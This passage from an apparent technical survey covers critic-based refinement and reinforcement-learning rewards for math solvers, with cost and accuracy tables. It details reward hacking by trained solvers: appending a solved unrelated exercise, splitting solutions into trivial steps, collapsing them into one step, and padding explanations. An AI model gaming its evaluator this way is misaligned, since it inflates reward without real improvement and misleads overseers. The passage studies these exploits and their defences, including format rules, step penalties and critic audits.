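| 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Tokens | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

The token counts are weighted by price, so six input tokens count as one output token. The progressive loop cost nearly eight times as much as direct solving and gained nine points, while the other loop cost ten times as much and gained four.

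Each method produced one solution per problem, so the totals depend on very few results. Problem 3 accounts for most of the gain in both loops, and problem 1 accounts for the rest in the progressive loop. Both loops lost two points on problem 5, either because revision made a better solution worse or because the loops started from a weaker one. A fair comparison at the same cost would be seven direct attempts, though these would still need a method for choosing among them.

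The researchers also tested a second set, Apex 2025, which has 12 competition problems harder than the IMO average. They repeated each setting three times. Accuracy rose over successive revisions under both kinds of checking, and progressive checking needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy. Some revisions made correct solutions wrong, but more of them corrected wrong solutions.

### Rewarding the solver

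Besides changing individual solutions, the critic can be used to train the solver. Its judgments serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the solver learns to write solutions that the critic rates highly. This matters most for tasks that have no answer key, such as proofs.

Shao and colleagues train their proof writer this way. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Their reward therefore covers both parts:

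R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high only if the writer's assessment of the proof agrees with that score and passes meta-verification, which checks that the reported problems are real. If the format is right, a sound proof that the writer correctly calls sound earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the writer admits the flaw and describes it accurately, and 0 if the writer claims that the proof is sound. The writer therefore earns the most by repairing any flaw before finishing.

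#### A critic against an answer key

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, the current version of *ScalePRM*, directly compare a critic's approval with true answers as the reward. They first taught the solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to mark its steps and its final answer, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, sampling 16 solutions to each. They use the two critics they trained on step-by-step majority votes, one that gives only verdicts and one that writes reasons first. The reward is the critic's final verdict on the whole solution, 1 or 0.

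The solver columns below show averages over six mathematics tests. The last solver column was calculated from the results for each test. It uses 16 attempts per problem, so it is less affected by luck.

| Reward | Critic's ProcessBench score | Solver accuracy, one attempt | Solver accuracy, mean of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| True answers | – | 43.9% | 41.4% |
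| Critic with verdicts only | 67.5 | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Critic with written reasons | 65.7 | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The solver trained with the critic that writes reasons beat the solver trained with the answer key on all six tests. This may be because an answer key rewards solutions that reach the right answer by luck, while a critic can reject them. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this. The critic also has twice as many parameters as the solver and learned from the judgments of a still larger model, so it may contain knowledge that an answer key doesn't.

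The critic that gave only verdicts had the higher ProcessBench score but trained a solver 3.3 points weaker on one attempt and 4.9 points weaker over 16 than the other critic did, so ProcessBench rank didn't predict which critic would be more useful as a reward. This comparison covers only two critics, apparently with one training run each, so it doesn't show that the benchmark is generally a poor guide. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that a solver in training keeps moving towards solutions the critic wrongly accepts, while the solutions in ProcessBench are fixed.

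Two simpler rewards failed. When a coin toss set the reward, accuracy stayed flat, so the gains don't come from training alone. Rahman and colleagues also rewarded each solution for agreeing with the most common answer among the 16. Accuracy at first matched that from rewarding true answers, but it collapsed after about 150 updates, when the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting had worked well for labelling the critics' training data, where the vote didn't influence the solutions.

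### How solvers exploited the critic

Training a model with a critic's approval as the reward can raise the reward without improving the solutions. This failure is called reward hacking, and Rahman and colleagues found three forms of it.

**Appending a solved problem.** One problem asks how many minutes a walk takes. The correct answer is 204, but the solver answered 2.5, a speed it had calculated along the way. It then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −1/2, and solved it correctly. The critic judged the added exercise and gave full reward. Within 50 to 100 updates, both step-level critics were giving almost every solution full reward, while accuracy on MATH500 fell to nearly zero. A third critic, which judged only the final answer, worked for about 400 updates before failing suddenly.

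The problem was fixed with a format rule that doesn't rely on the critic's judgment. A reply gets no reward unless it has exactly one marked answer, one boxed expression and no text after the answer. Both critic-based rewards in the table above include this rule.

**Splitting steps.** The second exploit appeared when the researchers added credit for individual steps. If the critic marks k of n steps correct and gives the final verdict y, this reward is

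r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.

If the critic marks steps 3 and 4 of the running example incorrect, the reward is 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.20. Adding 16 trivial but true steps would raise it to 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36 without fixing the double counting. Real solutions also gained steps like these during training. For one problem about number bases, the solver reached the right answer in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, with separate steps for restating the notation.

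Rewarding only the final verdict removes the incentive to add steps, and a penalty on the number of steps can do the same. Rahman and colleagues refer to such penalties but give no formula. They also needed one for a scheme that reinforces a step in an approved solution only if the critic marks that step correct, and discourages a step in a rejected solution only if the critic marks it incorrect. Without the penalty, solutions grew so long that the critic struggled to judge them and marked few steps as incorrect. With it, the scheme gave their best result on three of the tests, 44.0% against 41.1% for rewarding the final verdict alone, so step verdicts can improve results when the solver can't inflate them.

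**Packing everything into one step.** A third reward gave each correct step 1/K in a solution with K steps, and each incorrect step −1/K. Each step in a correct ten-step solution earns 0.1, but the same text written as a single step earns 1 for that step. The solver learned to write its whole solution as one step, leaving a step-level critic no separate steps to judge. The remedies are again a step penalty, this time to discourage single-step solutions, or a return to rewarding only the final verdict.

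### Testing a critic before training on it

A stronger critic makes reward hacking less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved for 200 updates but had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, so a short trial could have made the weaker judge look adequate. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

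*VeriGate* (2026) limits how much the solver can gain by exploiting a PRM. When the PRM's scores were the only reward, they rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. Its method uses the answer key by default and the PRM only when the key gives GRPO no training signal, such as when every solution in a group is wrong. This makes reward hacking much less likely, but the method still needs an answer key, which a critic might otherwise replace.

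The direction of a critic's errors seems to matter as well as their number. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a security policy allows or blocks a request. Software can compute the true reasons exactly, so the researchers could measure the real quality of every explanation during training. One of their flawed verifiers checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything. Its score from that verifier reached 0.94 out of 1, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exactly computed reward instead raised the true score to 0.87.

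Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality. They recorded how often it preferred the worse one and whether it tended to score too high or too low. The flawed verifier preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and tended to score too high, an early sign of the padding that followed. The harm recurred in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied.

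A similar audit would be easy to build for a mathematics critic, although explaining access rules is very different from proving theorems. An auditor could take solutions with known labels, append a solved exercise to some, split the steps of others and merge the steps of the rest. If the rewards go up although the mathematics hasn't changed, a solver trained on those rewards will probably learn to make the same changes.
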